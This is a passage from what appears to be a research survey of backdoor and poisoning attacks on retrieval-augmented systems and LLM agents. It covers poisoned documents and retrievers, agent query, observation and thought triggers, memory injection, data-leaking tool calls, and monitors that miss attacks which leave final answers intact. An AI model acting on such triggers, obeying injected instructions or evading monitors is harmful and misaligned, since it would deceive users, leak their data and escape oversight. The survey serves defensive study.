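For example, if the system retrieves the poisoned document for 90% of triggered questions and the language model then produces the payload 70% of the time, the attack success rate (ASR) is 63%, but a study that measures only retrieval would report 90%.

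### A retriever trained to misrank

The attacker can also change the retriever. Suppose the library's documents are all genuine, but the attacker has trained the question encoder to turn the triggered question into (1, 0). The page with the weekday hours now scores 1.00 and the page with the Sunday hours 0.96, so the retriever returns the wrong page.

Researchers had already attacked image search in this way when Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, backdoored a text retriever using grammatical errors as the trigger. Retriever training uses pairs of a question q and a passage p that answers it, and reduces

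Loss = −log [ exp(s(q, p)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, k)/τ) ]

where s is the score, τ controls how sharply training separates good matches from bad ones, and the sum runs over the candidate passages k, most of which are wrong. Training therefore raises the score of the correct passage relative to the others.

Long and colleagues added grammatical errors to both the question and the correct passage in 20% of the training pairs. The pairs still matched, so this was clean-label poisoning. The errors came from essays by learners of English and included wrong articles, verb forms and noun endings. Because few of the incorrect passages contained such errors, the retriever learned to match questions that had errors with passages that had them too.

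Another experiment supports this explanation. In ordinary training, some poisoned passages also served as wrong answers to other poisoned questions, which taught the retriever not to rely on errors alone. When the researchers prevented this, the share of ungrammatical questions that retrieved a planted passage in the top five rose from 10.3% to 50.1%. The attack also became easier to notice, because the share for grammatical questions rose from 0.3% to 7.2%.

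In the main test, the researchers planted 10,000 passages with errors in a store of 21 million. The table shows the share of questions for which the backdoored retriever returned at least one planted passage. A retriever gives the same result each time, so each question needs only one attempt.

| Questions | Top 5, no errors | Top 5, errors | Top 50, no errors | Top 50, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
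| Natural Questions | 0.5% | 18.9% | 2.3% | 46.0% |
| WebQuestions | 0.3% | 12.5% | 3.7% | 35.3% |
| CuratedTREC | 0.4% | 8.8% | 3.6% | 31.1% |
| TriviaQA | 0.8% | 41.9% | 4.7% | 73.5% |
| SQuAD | 1.5% | 52.2% | 6.1% | 74.0% |

These are retrieval rates, so they do not show how often a language model would repeat the content of the planted passages. The main comparison also tests the clean retriever only on correct questions, so it does not show how many planted passages that retriever would return for ungrammatical ones. Long and colleagues emphasise that they poisoned only 0.048% of the document store, but the attack also required poisoning a fifth of the retriever's training data, which an attacker who can only edit a few web pages could not do.

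#### Fixed documents and ordinary words

In *TrojanRAG* (2024), the attacker trains the retriever directly, plants documents for it to retrieve, and publishes the result as a tool for updating a language model's knowledge. The attacker needs no access to the language model. The trigger can be a particular string or a particular meaning. Clop and Teglia (2024) also combine a backdoored retriever with a planted document. Their retriever returns one fixed document for questions on a chosen topic. That document contains a prompt injection, so the language model receives an instruction as well as misleading information.

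Ordinary words can work as triggers too. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) describes a retriever that fetches insecure code when a programmer's request contains a word such as "file" or "get". Each trigger word occurred in about 6% to 8% of the requests. The attacker doesn't have to insert the trigger into the prompt, because programmers already use these words, but a trigger this common gives a tester more chances to notice the backdoor.

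#### A backdoor with no planted documents

All of these retriever attacks also require the attacker to get a document into the victim's store, which may be impossible if the store holds only a curated collection of scientific papers. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) removes this requirement. The attacker publishes a backdoored retriever, which the victim downloads and uses on unaltered documents.

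One attack targets an agent that searches repeatedly and writes its own queries. This agent adds the user's original question to every query, so a trigger in that question reaches the retriever each time. The attack trains the retriever to favour irrelevant passages when it sees the trigger, and about 9% of the training examples are poisoned. The agent's answers are scored from 0 to 100 by how many words they share with the correct ones. On HotpotQA, the agent with one backdoored retriever scored 54.0 on questions without the trigger word "author" and 25.6 on questions with it. With the original retriever, it had scored 55.5.

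Across two retrievers, two datasets and three inserted triggers, the trigger lowered the score by 18.8 to 30.9 points. When the trigger was absent, backdoor training changed the score by at most 1.9 points. Xu and colleagues also trained retrievers to keep returning one genuine document as the agent's queries changed, and to choose passages that kept the agent searching, which wastes the victim's time and computing power even if the final answer is correct.

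### What removes each backdoor

Because a RAG system has separate parts, a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor by replacing the part that contains it. Some of the entries below are inferred from how the attack works rather than tested directly.

| Design | What the attacker alters | Storage location | Trigger | New language model | New retriever | Planted documents deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
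| PoisonedRAG | Documents | Document store | None apart from the question | Attack remains | Attack usually remains | Attack ends |
| Phantom, BadRAG | Documents | Document store | A word, phrase or subject | Attack may remain | Attack may end | Attack ends |
| Long and colleagues | Retriever's training data and documents | Retriever weights and document store | Grammatical errors | Attack remains | Attack probably ends | Payload ends, but the retriever stays backdoored |
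| *TrojanRAG* | Retriever and documents | Retriever weights and document store | A string or meaning | Attack may remain | Attack probably ends | Payload ends, but the retriever stays backdoored |
| Clop and Teglia | Retriever and documents | Retriever weights and document store | A topic | Attack may remain | Attack probably ends | Payload ends, but the retriever stays backdoored |
| Xu and colleagues | Retriever | Retriever weights | A word or symbol | Attack remains | Attack ends | There are none to delete |

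The evidence is strongest for PoisonedRAG. Its black-box poisoned texts had an attack success rate of 95% to 97% on Natural Questions with three different retrievers, and they worked on all eight language models tested. Changing the retriever or the language model would therefore do little to stop the attack, while deleting the poisoned texts removes the false claims.

When a backdoor combines planted documents with a compromised retriever, deleting the documents stops the payload but leaves a retriever that will respond to new planted documents. Replacing the retriever fixes this, but the new encoder has to compute a new vector for every document.

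A RAG system can also contain a backdoor in the language model that writes the answers. Replacing the retriever or cleaning the document store would not remove it. *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) describes a model trained to reveal the retrieved documents when it sees a trigger. On medical questions, the backdoor also made the model more vulnerable to three ordinary prompt injections without the trigger, which might make the backdoor detectable. These injections succeeded at most 1.0% of the time against the original model and at least 16.0% of the time against the backdoored one.

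## Agents: triggers in queries, observations and reasoning steps

A basic retrieval system reads outside text once, before it answers. An agent can read more outside text after every action, so a trigger can reach the model partway through a task. The payload can also be something the agent does during the task, while its final answer remains correct. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) based their classification of agent backdoors on these two possibilities in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*.

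They describe an agent that thinks, acts and then reads the result. If q is the user's request, and t, a and o are the thought, action and observation at each step, a run is the sequence

q, t₁, a₁, o₁, t₂, a₂, o₂, …, t_N, a_N

An observation is whatever an action returns, such as a page of search results, and the last action delivers the final result. Training on example runs reduces

Loss = −Σ log P(t_i, a_i | q, earlier thoughts, actions and observations)

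The training objective sums over every step of a task, so an attacker who supplies poisoned runs can train the model to take a wrong action at any step.

### One shopping task, three attacks

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy white sneakers for under $80. The Query-Attack and Observation-Attack examples below follow experiments by Yang and colleagues, in which the attacker wanted the agent to buy Adidas shoes. The Thought-Attack example is hypothetical, because they tested that attack on translation.

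| Step | Clean agent | Query-Attack | Observation-Attack | Thought-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | White sneakers under $80 | Same; "sneakers" is the trigger | Same | Same; "sneakers" is the trigger |
| First action | Searches for white sneakers | Searches for white Adidas sneakers | Searches for white sneakers | Sends the request to the attacker's price-comparison service, then searches |
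| Observation | Shoes from several brands | Adidas shoes | Shoes from several brands; "Adidas" is the trigger | Shoes from several brands |
| Final action | Buys the best match | Buys an Adidas pair | Buys an Adidas pair, even if another is better | Buys the best match |

A Query-Attack doesn't have to take effect immediately. An agent asked to delete one file could open the right folder and list its contents as usual, then delete everything in it. An Observation-Attack can't begin before the second step, because the agent has no observations at the first.

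Of the three names, "query" and "observation" describe where the trigger appears, while "thought" describes where the altered behaviour appears. Yang and colleagues first divide attacks by whether they change the final result, then divide only those that do by the trigger's position. *DemonAgent* (2025), which presents a later attack, lists the three names side by side without this two-step division.

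BadChain adds a false step to the model's reasoning, but it isn't a Thought-Attack because it also changes the answer. The same is true of DarkMind, which the survey *Large Language Model Agent* (2025) describes as changing outcomes during the reasoning without a trigger in the user's input.

### How much poison the attacks needed

For the Query-Attack and Observation-Attack, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on AgentInstruct, a set of 1,866 example runs from six kinds of task, including 351 from online shopping. GPT-4, instructed to favour Adidas, wrote up to 50 poisoned runs for each attack. The researchers tested each model on 100 requests for sneakers, apparently with one run per request.

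| Poisoned runs | Share of all training runs | Share of shopping runs | ASR, Query-Attack | ASR, Observation-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.8% | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 7.9% | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 2.1% | 10.2% | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 2.6% | 12.5% | 100% | 78% |

Unrelated training data gave little protection against the Query-Attack. When the researchers added about 3,800 ordinary conversations, the 50 poisoned runs made up only 0.9% of the data, but the ASR was still 99%. The Observation-Attack's ASR fell to 64%. Clean examples on the same subject may give more protection. With a wider set of trigger words, such as "shirts" and "boots", the two attacks' ASRs were 68% and 61%. Yang and colleagues attribute these rates to clean runs in which similar words led to other brands. Clean examples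 about Joe Biden had weakened the topic backdoor of Yan and colleagues in the same way.

The agents poisoned with 50 runs still completed 94% of sneaker requests under the Query-Attack and 89% under the Observation-Attack, but their purchases fitted the requests less well. On a 100-point score for fit, they fell from 65.4 to 48.3 under the Query-Attack and from 64.5 to 40.0 under the Observation-Attack. Some of the second drop may come from the extra training, since a model trained on 50 additional unpoisoned runs scored 54.8 on the same test.

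The Observation-Attack experiment also leaves some doubt about where the trigger was. All the poisoned runs and test requests concerned sneakers, and an agent can choose Adidas only if Adidas appears in the search results. The agent may therefore have learned to prefer Adidas whenever someone asks for sneakers, which would put the trigger in the query. Testing requests for other goods, with Adidas products among the results, would help to settle this. In a similar check on the Query-Attack, Yang and colleagues gave the poisoned agents 200 shopping requests without the word "sneakers". The agents chose Adidas for at most 1% of them, and only when the request was for shoes.

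#### Poison made of honest examples

For the Thought-Attack, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 4,000 runs from ToolBench, a collection of examples in which a model calls software tools. Eighty of the runs were translation tasks that any of three tools could perform. The attacker wanted the agent to use one of these tools, so the researchers varied the share of the 80 runs that called it, from none to all. The poisoned agents became more likely to call that tool and completed about as many tasks as a clean agent.

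Every poisoned run was a genuine example with a working tool, and the attacker only chose which examples to include. An inspector who read the runs one at a time would find nothing wrong, but a count of the tools used across all 80 would show the pattern. The trigger was the subject of the request, as in the attack by Yan and colleagues.

The chosen tool was a harmless stand-in for one the attacker controls. Yang and colleagues measured how often the agent used only that tool. They also measured how often it called the tool at least once, because a single call is enough to leak the user's text. They checked whether the agent completed the task, which is weaker evidence than showing that its translations matched a clean agent's.

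### BadAgent: who supplies the trigger

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *BadAgent*, divide attacks by whether the attacker can reach the agent directly. In an active attack, the attacker types the trigger into the agent's input. In a passive attack, the attacker leaves it somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page. They tested three tasks from AgentInstruct:

- **Operating system (active):** a short phrase in a request to count the files in a folder makes the agent download and run a hostile program. In their example, the agent then counts the files and gives the right answer.
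- **Web navigation (passive):** the agent clicks an invisible button on a page.
- **Shopping (passive):** the agent buys a product that the attacker has listed.

Active attacks and Query-Attacks both put the trigger in the request, but different people put it there. An active attacker needs access to the agent, whereas ordinary users type "sneakers" without knowing what it does. The active-passive division also doesn't record whether the final result is wrong, so the attacks fit better on a grid:

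| Position of the trigger | Final result changes | Final result stays correct |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Query-Attack | Thought-Attack as tested on translation; *BadAgent*'s operating-system example |
| Observation | Observation-Attack; *BadAgent*'s shopping attack | *BadAgent*'s web-navigation attack, if the agent goes on to finish the task |

On three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, *BadAgent*'s attack success rate (ASR) was between 85% and 100%, averaged over five runs, and the payload never appeared without the trigger. The test sets were small, and the one for shopping had about 35 tasks. The poison rate was also very high, but the exact rate is unclear because Wang and colleagues state that they poisoned 50% of the training data, yet list some of the same results under 100% in another comparison. At a poison rate of 20%, the operating-system attack had an ASR of 100%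 with one fine-tuning method and 35% with another.

The payload also sometimes disrupted the rest of the agents' work, which the operating-system example does not show. On triggered tasks, the agents carried out between 37% and 69% of the correct steps, not counting the payload, compared with 61% to 72% on clean tasks. This disruption could reveal the attack.

### The agent's own past as a trigger

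An agent also reads its own earlier actions, so these can contain a trigger too. In *Silent Sabotage*, Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated four-legged robots that had to find their way out of a room. At each step, a language model received a summary of the robot's surroundings and a list of its recent movements, then chose the next movement. The attacker supplied the controller as an online service and had added a rule to its hidden instructions that the robot must stop after a certain turn and two sideways steps.

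The experiment used three language models, three robots and three rooms, with ten trials for each combination. Without the trigger, the robots left the room within four minutes in 240 of 270 trials. With the trigger, they left in one trial, where the robot had started so close to the door that it was out before the attack began.

However, the researchers wrote the three movements into the robot's history by hand after its first 20 steps. The experiment shows that the models obeyed the rule, but it did not measure how often a robot would make those movements on its own. An attacker needs a sequence that is rare enough not to appear in testing but common enough to occur in use. The study also used no physical robots.

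This backdoor is stored in the prompt, like the hidden rules in customized assistants. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes a robot backdoor trained into the model's weights. Its trigger is an altered reading of the robot's joint positions, which the model receives throughout a poisoned training episode regardless of their actual positions.

Triggers of this kind are older than language-model agents. Yang and colleagues note that attacks on agents trained by reinforcement learning had already used particular actions, or changes to what the agent perceives, as triggers. A sentence in a prompt can now set up such a trigger. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) classifies attacks differently, by whether they target planning, memory or tools.

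### Coding agents and further training

Coding agents are an attractive target because running commands is part of their normal work. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study from November, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. Both routes store the backdoor in the weights but insert it at different stages. A victim who trains on a poisoned dataset unknowingly adds the backdoor, whereas a poisoned checkpoint already contains it. Poisoned web text in a pretraining corpus can produce a similar payload.

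Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that such a backdoor is a rule the model has learned, so scanning a checkpoint for malicious code would not find it.

Companies often fine-tune the checkpoints they download, and studies disagree about whether this weakens backdoors. Clean fine-tuning barely changed *BadAgent*'s backdoors, whose ASR stayed at or above 90% in every test, even when the defender knew which layers the attacker had altered. But Zhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on programming tasks reduced the ASR of ordinary backdoors to 20% or less. The amount of clean data may explain part of the difference, because *BadAgent*'s defender had only about 105 clean shopping runs.

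Huang and colleagues, who tested planting a second backdoor and then training it away, also tracked the original backdoors that the first step did not erase. In their August study, these were about 44% of the total:

- **Rerouted (19%):** the old trigger now sets off the new payload.
- **Persistent (15%):** the old trigger still sets off the old payload.
- **Partly preserved (10%):** a weakened form of the old backdoor remains.

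Rerouting could mislead a defender who measures only the attacker's payload. Suppose the attacker's trigger is a city in the user's profile and the payload is deleting a folder. If the defender plants a backdoor that changes a password, the same city may cause a password change instead. The deletions stop, but the agent still responds to the attacker's trigger. The researchers detected such cases by training each agent to write a set phrase when it recognised a trigger, which let them measure recognition separately from the action.

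The original backdoor never fully persisted when the attacker's and defender's triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't choose a matching type, but could try several. How the defender trains the second backdoor away may also matter. Teaching the agent to acknowledge the known trigger and refuse the harmful action reduced the original backdoor's ASR to below 5% in 14 of 18 cases, compared with 21 of 22 when the agent learned to ignore the trigger.

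Attackers can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several in the same model. Planting a defensive backdoor erased 56% of the original backdoors when the model had just one, but only about 36% when it had two to four. Training the defensive backdoor away then brought the original backdoors below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. All these experiments used one model and one set of agent tasks.

The triggers in this study included the user's location and network address, which the agent read in its system prompt (the standing instructions and background information it receives before any request). Neither "query" nor "observation" describes the system prompt well. After carrying out the payload, the agent returned to the user's task, so many of these attacks could have left the final answer correct.

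### Checking answers and checking actions

A monitor that checks only final answers cannot detect an attack that leaves them unchanged. If the answers have the same distribution with and without the trigger, any test that wrongly flags 5% of clean runs will also flag only 5% of attacked runs. Likewise, an attack success rate (ASR) based on final answers would be no higher for a perfectly reliable Thought-Attack than for a clean agent.

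Inspecting the model's internal activity may help, but DAN, an existing defence for text classifiers, did poorly when Yang and colleagues tested it. DAN measures how far the model's internal activity departs from its activity on clean examples. Set to reject 5% of clean examples, it missed at least 95% of Query-Attacks and every Observation-Attack. When they specified which step to examine, it still missed at least 82% of Query-Attacks and every Observation-Attack. They suggest that the difference is hard to detect because the attacker's part of a thought is often a short phrase in a long text. They did not test DAN on the Thought-Attack.

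A record of the agent's actions gives a defender more evidence than its final answer alone. In *BadAgent*'s operating-system example, the user wants to know how many files are in a folder. That task doesn't require downloading a program, so a monitor can flag the download without knowing the trigger, even if the final count is right.

The translation attack is harder to catch because each call to the chosen tool looks legitimate. A defender would have to compare many runs. If a clean agent picked at random among three tools, ten requests in a row would all go to one particular tool only about once in 59,000 tries. But clean agents can have strong preferences too, so the defender needs a trusted agent's record for comparison. A consistent preference is only a reason to investigate the tool.

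For the robot, Obidov and colleagues propose flagging unusual sequences of movements, though they did not test this. The trigger would appear in the record before the robot stopped, but a monitor that hasn't been given the sequence would have to flag every rare manoeuvre. The monitor could also miss *StepTrigger* (2026), an attack on legged robots triggered by a pattern in their contact with the ground.

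Reading a record afterwards won't undo a deletion or recover leaked data, so some controls have to apply before the agent acts. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports Microsoft's advice to limit agents' permissions and outgoing network traffic, run their code in isolation and require human approval for high-impact actions. Approval could stop the hostile download, but a person asked to approve a routine translation would have little reason to refuse.

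## Agent memory and tools: triggers that persist across steps

An attack on an agent may continue after one harmful action is blocked, because the agent keeps and reuses much of what it has read. *BackdoorAgent*, a framework for testing such attacks, focuses on this reuse and sorts attacks by whether they enter through planning, memory or tools.

At each step t, the agent writes a plan p, gets records m from its memory and receives a tool's reply o. All three feed into the next step:

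x_{t+1} = x_t ∪ {p_t, m_t, o_t}

s_{t+1} = UpdateState(s_t; p_t, m_t, o_t)

Here x is the context, meaning all the text the model can read, and s is information the agent keeps in other forms, such as cached results or an index of its memory. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up a customer database, and the request contains a trigger. An attacker could exploit any of the three components:

| Component | What the attacker changes | How the agent reuses it |
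|---|---|---|
| Planning | The plan gains a line about deleting inactive accounts. | The agent rereads its plan and treats the line as already decided. |
| Memory | The agent retrieves a planted record of an earlier job in which it deleted such accounts. | The agent follows the precedent, and may retrieve it again for a later job. |
| Tools | The database's reply falsely describes the accounts as duplicates. | The agent bases its next plan on the false reply. |

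In the first equation, a plan, a record and a reply all stay in the context for the same length of time, usually until the task ends. The memory store normally outlasts the task. A trigger's effects can therefore persist across steps, across tasks, or both.

### What the persistence figures measure

*BackdoorAgent* covers four applications, each with its own payload. The payloads make a question-answering agent give a wrong answer, a coding agent delete a database, a web-shopping agent buy the wrong item, and a driving agent stop suddenly. The researchers ran seven existing attacks on 14 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek.

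For agents that use GPT models, the abstract gives "trigger persistence" rates of 43.58% for planning, 77.97% for memory and 60.28% for tools. These numbers are average attack success rates (ASRs) from the paper's detailed results. The researchers did not count how many steps a trigger lasted. They label each attack "short-term", "session-persistent" or "long-term" based on its design, not on measurements.

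The averages cover two models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, and three of the four applications. The table breaks them down by attack, and each test was apparently run once.

| Component | Attack | Coding | Questions | Driving | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | BadChain | 56.2% | 23.9% | 50.6% | 43.6% |
| Memory | PoisonedRAG | 75.5% | 92.4% | 76.4% | 81.4% |
| Memory | TrojanRAG | 91.8% | 35.2% | 95.2% | 74.1% |
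| Memory | AgentPoison | 88.2% | 53.1% | 94.0% | 78.4% |
| Tools | AdvAgent | 82.8% | 90.3% | 90.0% | 87.7% |
| Tools | DemonAgent | 4.0% | 22.2% | 72.4% | 32.9% |

The planning figure comes from a single attack, because the other planning attack, BadAgent, requires access to the model's weights. The tool figure averages two attacks, one that beat every memory attack and one that hardly worked on coding. A different choice of attacks could easily have put tools first.

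The ASR for memory attacks also depends on how much of the store the attacker controls. In the published version of *BackdoorAgent*, it was 53.06% at a poison rate of 10% (below the figure for tools), 77.97% at 20%, and 97.72% at 50%. The January preprint gave the 77.97% figure without this comparison.

The averages exclude web shopping. Only one of the two models, GPT-4o mini, was tested on that task, and its ASR was between 0% and 8.9%. Including those results would lower the three averages to about 37%, 68% and 52%.

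The researchers explain the difference between components by how often planted text returns to the context. A memory record can return with every retrieval, while a plan is shorter-lived. Memory attacks also used the most tokens, which fits this explanation but does not test it. Memory had the highest average for four of the five model families, and tools had the highest for DeepSeek. The newer GPT-5.2 had a similar pattern to the smaller GPT models, with averages of 36%, 71% and 58%.

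Attack success depended as much on the application as on the component. On the five open models, BadChain succeeded in 12% to 22% of coding and question-answering tests but in more than 92% of driving tests. The researchers suggest that small errors build up when each action changes the situation the agent faces next. But a sudden stop can happen in a single step, so the result does not show that errors accumulated.

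The results for questions also contain a contradiction. The payload is a wrong answer, and the researchers say they measured attack success and accuracy on the same triggered runs, so the two rates should add up to at most 100%. For PoisonedRAG on GPT-5 mini, they add up to 150.9%, so at least one of them must measure something else.

### AgentPoison: a trigger designed for retrieval

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks agents that look up similar past cases before acting, and it needs to poison far less than 20% of the memory store. Each record in the memory pairs an earlier request with its solution. The attacker adds a few records whose requests contain a trigger and whose solutions contain a harmful action. When a new request contains the same trigger, the agent should retrieve these records and copy the action.

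As in other attacks on retrieval, an encoder E turns each request into a vector, and the agent fetches the records with the most similar vectors. The attacker looks for a trigger τ that moves any request into a part of the vector space that ordinary requests do not occupy. If q_j are sample requests, c_n the centres of the main groups of ordinary records, and Ē(τ) the average vector of the triggered requests, the attacker minimises L_uni + λ L_cpt, where

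L_uni = −(average distance between E(q_j with τ) and c_n)

L_cpt = average distance between E(q_j with τ) and Ē(τ)

The first term, L_uni, pushes triggered requests away from ordinary records, and the second, L_cpt, pulls them together. Suppose the ordinary records lie near (1, 0). One candidate trigger moves both sample requests to (0, 1), while another moves one request to (0, 1) and the other to (0, −1). Both triggers have an L_uni of −1.41, but L_cpt is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. A record planted at (0, 1) matches both requests under the first trigger. Under the second, the request at (0, −1) is closer to the ordinary records than to the planted one, so the agent would retrieve ordinary records for it.

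The trigger must also make the model likely to choose the harmful action and must sound fairly natural. The search starts with phrases related to the agent's task and replaces one token at a time. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, discards those that fail the other two requirements, and keeps the best few candidates for the next round.

Chen and colleagues tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that handles health records. For each agent, the table gives averages over two language models and two retrievers, apparently with one run per test.

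| Agent | Planted records | Poison rate | Retrieved only planted records | Chose the harmful action after such a retrieval | Final harmful effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 in about 23,000 | 0.09% | 81.2% | 80.3% | 57.5% |
| Questions | 4 in about 10,000 | 0.04% | 63.8% | 43.1% | 68.5% |
| Health records | 2 in about 700 | 0.29% | 98.4% | 54.7% | 61.6% |

The abstract claims an average attack success rate above 80% on each agent with a poison rate below 0.1%. Only the retrieval rate averages about 80% across the agents, and it is just 63.8% for the question-answering agent. The final effect averages about 63%. The health-records agent also exceeds the stated poison rate, though with only two poisoned records.

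Counts of the final effect may include ordinary failures. In one experiment on the health-records agent with Llama 3, the model chose the harmful action after only 7.7% of successful retrievals, yet the researchers counted the final effect in 68.9% of tests. Without an attack, that agent completed 32.8% of its tasks correctly.

There is stronger evidence that optimizing the trigger improves retrieval. On the driving agent with GPT-3.5, all the retrieved records were planted in 80.0% of tests with AgentPoison's trigger, compared with 43.2% with BadChain's. The difference in the final effect was smaller, at 56.8% for AgentPoison and 44.0% for BadChain. Removing L_uni from the search lowered AgentPoison's retrieval rate to 57.4%, and removing L_cpt lowered it to 63.0%. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by an average of only 0.74 percentage points.

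The attacker needs to write to the agent's memory, know its encoder while searching for the trigger, and get that trigger into a user's request. Triggers found with one encoder also worked on others, so the attacker may not need to know the exact encoder. Direct write access may also be unnecessary. Chu cites MINJA, which gets records into an agent's memory through ordinary queries, with a reported success rate of 98.2% for this step.

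### Following one poisoned reply through later sessions

AgentPoison starts with the records already in the store, so it does not show what happens as an agent adds to its memory. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one malicious instruction to a tool's reply, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. Each task began with a fresh context, so the instruction could reach later tasks only through memory.

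Persistence here means that a later task retrieves an entry that the poisoned session wrote or changed. Propagation means that the agent copies the instruction into further entries and later retrieves one of those. Before the attacker tuned the instruction's wording, 60% to 82% of the tasks that retrieved the instruction retrieved it only from the original entries, depending on the memory system. Tuning reduced this share to between 37% and 63%, so propagation became more common.

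The next table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems when all tasks came from one area of work, such as banking or travel.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the instruction | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | The same, with tuned wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
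| Mem0 | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Persistence depends heavily on how the memory works. Mem0 extracts facts from each session, and it failed to store the untuned instruction nearly 40% of the time. Graphiti almost always stored the instruction, but it retrieves facts about how people and things are related, which can leave the instruction out. In most tasks where the agent retrieved the untuned instruction, it did not carry the instruction out, so retrieval did not reliably predict harm.

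A fuller memory weakened the attack. When the agent already remembered about 50 conversations and its tasks came from several areas, it did what the attacker wanted in at most 5.3% of later tasks. With Memora, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of the task sequences.

Some of these stored prompt injections are also backdoors. For example, an instruction to misdirect every invoice has no effect until someone asks the agent to send one, so the subject of the request works as a trigger.

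### Honest tools and malicious tools

A "tool attack" can mean that the model misuses a legitimate tool or that the tool itself is malicious. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) studies an attack of the first kind, called Back-Reveal, in which the memory and search tools work as intended. The attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as an assistant for a particular field. When a request contains certain ordinary words from that field, the model retrieves the agent's stored information about the user and sends it to the attacker's server, disguised as a search request.

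The researchers trained three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters for livestreamers, dementia carers and students of AI. Triggers combined one to five words, and each trigger had 2,500 poisoned training examples. On 1,000 triggered requests per setting, the average attack success rate (ASR) over three runs with different random seeds was between 94.3% and 98.8%. An attack counted as successful if the model wrote both tool calls in the right order. The researchers ran these calls in an isolated system with invented user data.

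Triggers of two or more words caused the tool calls in at most 0.3% of 5,000 requests meant to be harmless. But these were general requests from the Alpaca dataset, and few of them would concern dementia care or livestreaming. Requests from the same field as the trigger, containing only some of its words, would have been a harder test.

The attacker's server can also return text that steers the conversation towards more personal details. Filters on search results often blocked direct requests for these details. When a second model wrote a factual passage with the same aim, 81% to 87% of the replies got past both the ranking system and a security filter.

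Zhang and Pei estimate that five turns of conversation would reveal about 7.8 of ten personal details. They calculated this from the success rates of the separate steps rather than measuring it in conversations. But their formula, in which one failed turn ends the leak, gives only 5.2 to 6.5 for the same rates. They call their estimate an upper bound because it assumes that users keep cooperating.

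The filters in these tests check the agent's inputs, but the stolen data leave in an outgoing request. Zhang and Pei therefore recommend, but did not test, limiting which servers an agent can contact, inspecting outgoing requests, and preventing the same run from both reading private memory and contacting arbitrary servers.

A malicious tool can compromise an agent even when the underlying model is clean. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that gives each tool a description for the model to read. Chu describes malicious MCP servers that get agents to leak data by hiding instructions in these descriptions. The agent may read a description before it has used the tool, whereas a malicious output reaches it only after a call. Such an output may also come from a legitimate tool that fetched a malicious web page.

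These differences affect what a defender has to remove:

| Source of the attack | Storage location | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to misuse tools | Model weights | Replacing or retraining the model |
| A malicious tool description | The tool's listing | Disconnecting the tool |
| A malicious tool output | The tool, or the page or file it reads | Blocking the source, and deleting anything the agent saved from it |

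Back-Reveal combines two of these sources, a backdoored model and the malicious output that the attacker's server returns to it. Disconnecting the server would stop the leak but leave the backdoor in the weights.

### Are components stages?

*BackdoorAgent* calls planning, memory and tools "stages". Unlike pretraining and fine-tuning, these are not lifecycle stages, because all three operate after deployment and an agent can use them repeatedly in any order. The paper accounts for this by letting each agent call its memory or tools several times in one step.

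A defender also cannot tell from the component when the attacker acted. *BackdoorAgent* classifies both PoisonedRAG and TrojanRAG as memory attacks, but PoisonedRAG only adds documents to a store, while TrojanRAG also requires training the retriever. Its planning category contains BadAgent, which changes the model's weights, and BadChain, which changes only the prompt. A defender would need different controls to prevent the insertion in each attack.

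The case for treating a write to memory as an insertion stage is stronger, because the write happens at a particular time and a defender can inspect the new entry before a later task retrieves it. In *MemoryDojo*, the malicious instruction enters through a tool, stays in memory and affects a later plan. Recording the attack's insertion stage, storage location and activation stage separately, rather than filing it under any one component, would keep its whole route visible.

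## Weights changed after training: edits, adapters and compression

Attackers can also put a backdoor into a model's weights after training, by altering the model file or by exploiting how people adapt and share model files. Surveys that divide the lifecycle into pretraining, fine-tuning and inference have no stage for this, which is one reason they disagree about where to classify attacks that edit weights.

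Release and reuse make sense as a separate stage because the attacker needs a different kind of access. The attacker has to change a model file or persuade people to download an altered copy, whereas poisoning a dataset relies on someone else's training run and poisoning a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Help Net Security reports that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give an attacker access to a company's own models. On public sites, the attacker can upload a file. Zeng, Severi and colleagues note in *Lazare, veni foras* that people often run a fine-tuned, merged or compressed copy of a model instead of the original release.

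### BadEdit: a layer as a store of associations

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, planted backdoors with a technique that other researchers had developed to correct facts in a language model. The technique treats part of each layer, the feed-forward network, as a store of keys and values. When the model reads "The CEO of Apple is", the first half of the network turns the phrase into a list of numbers, the key k. A matrix W then turns the key into another list, the value v, which steers the model towards "Tim Cook":

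v = Wk

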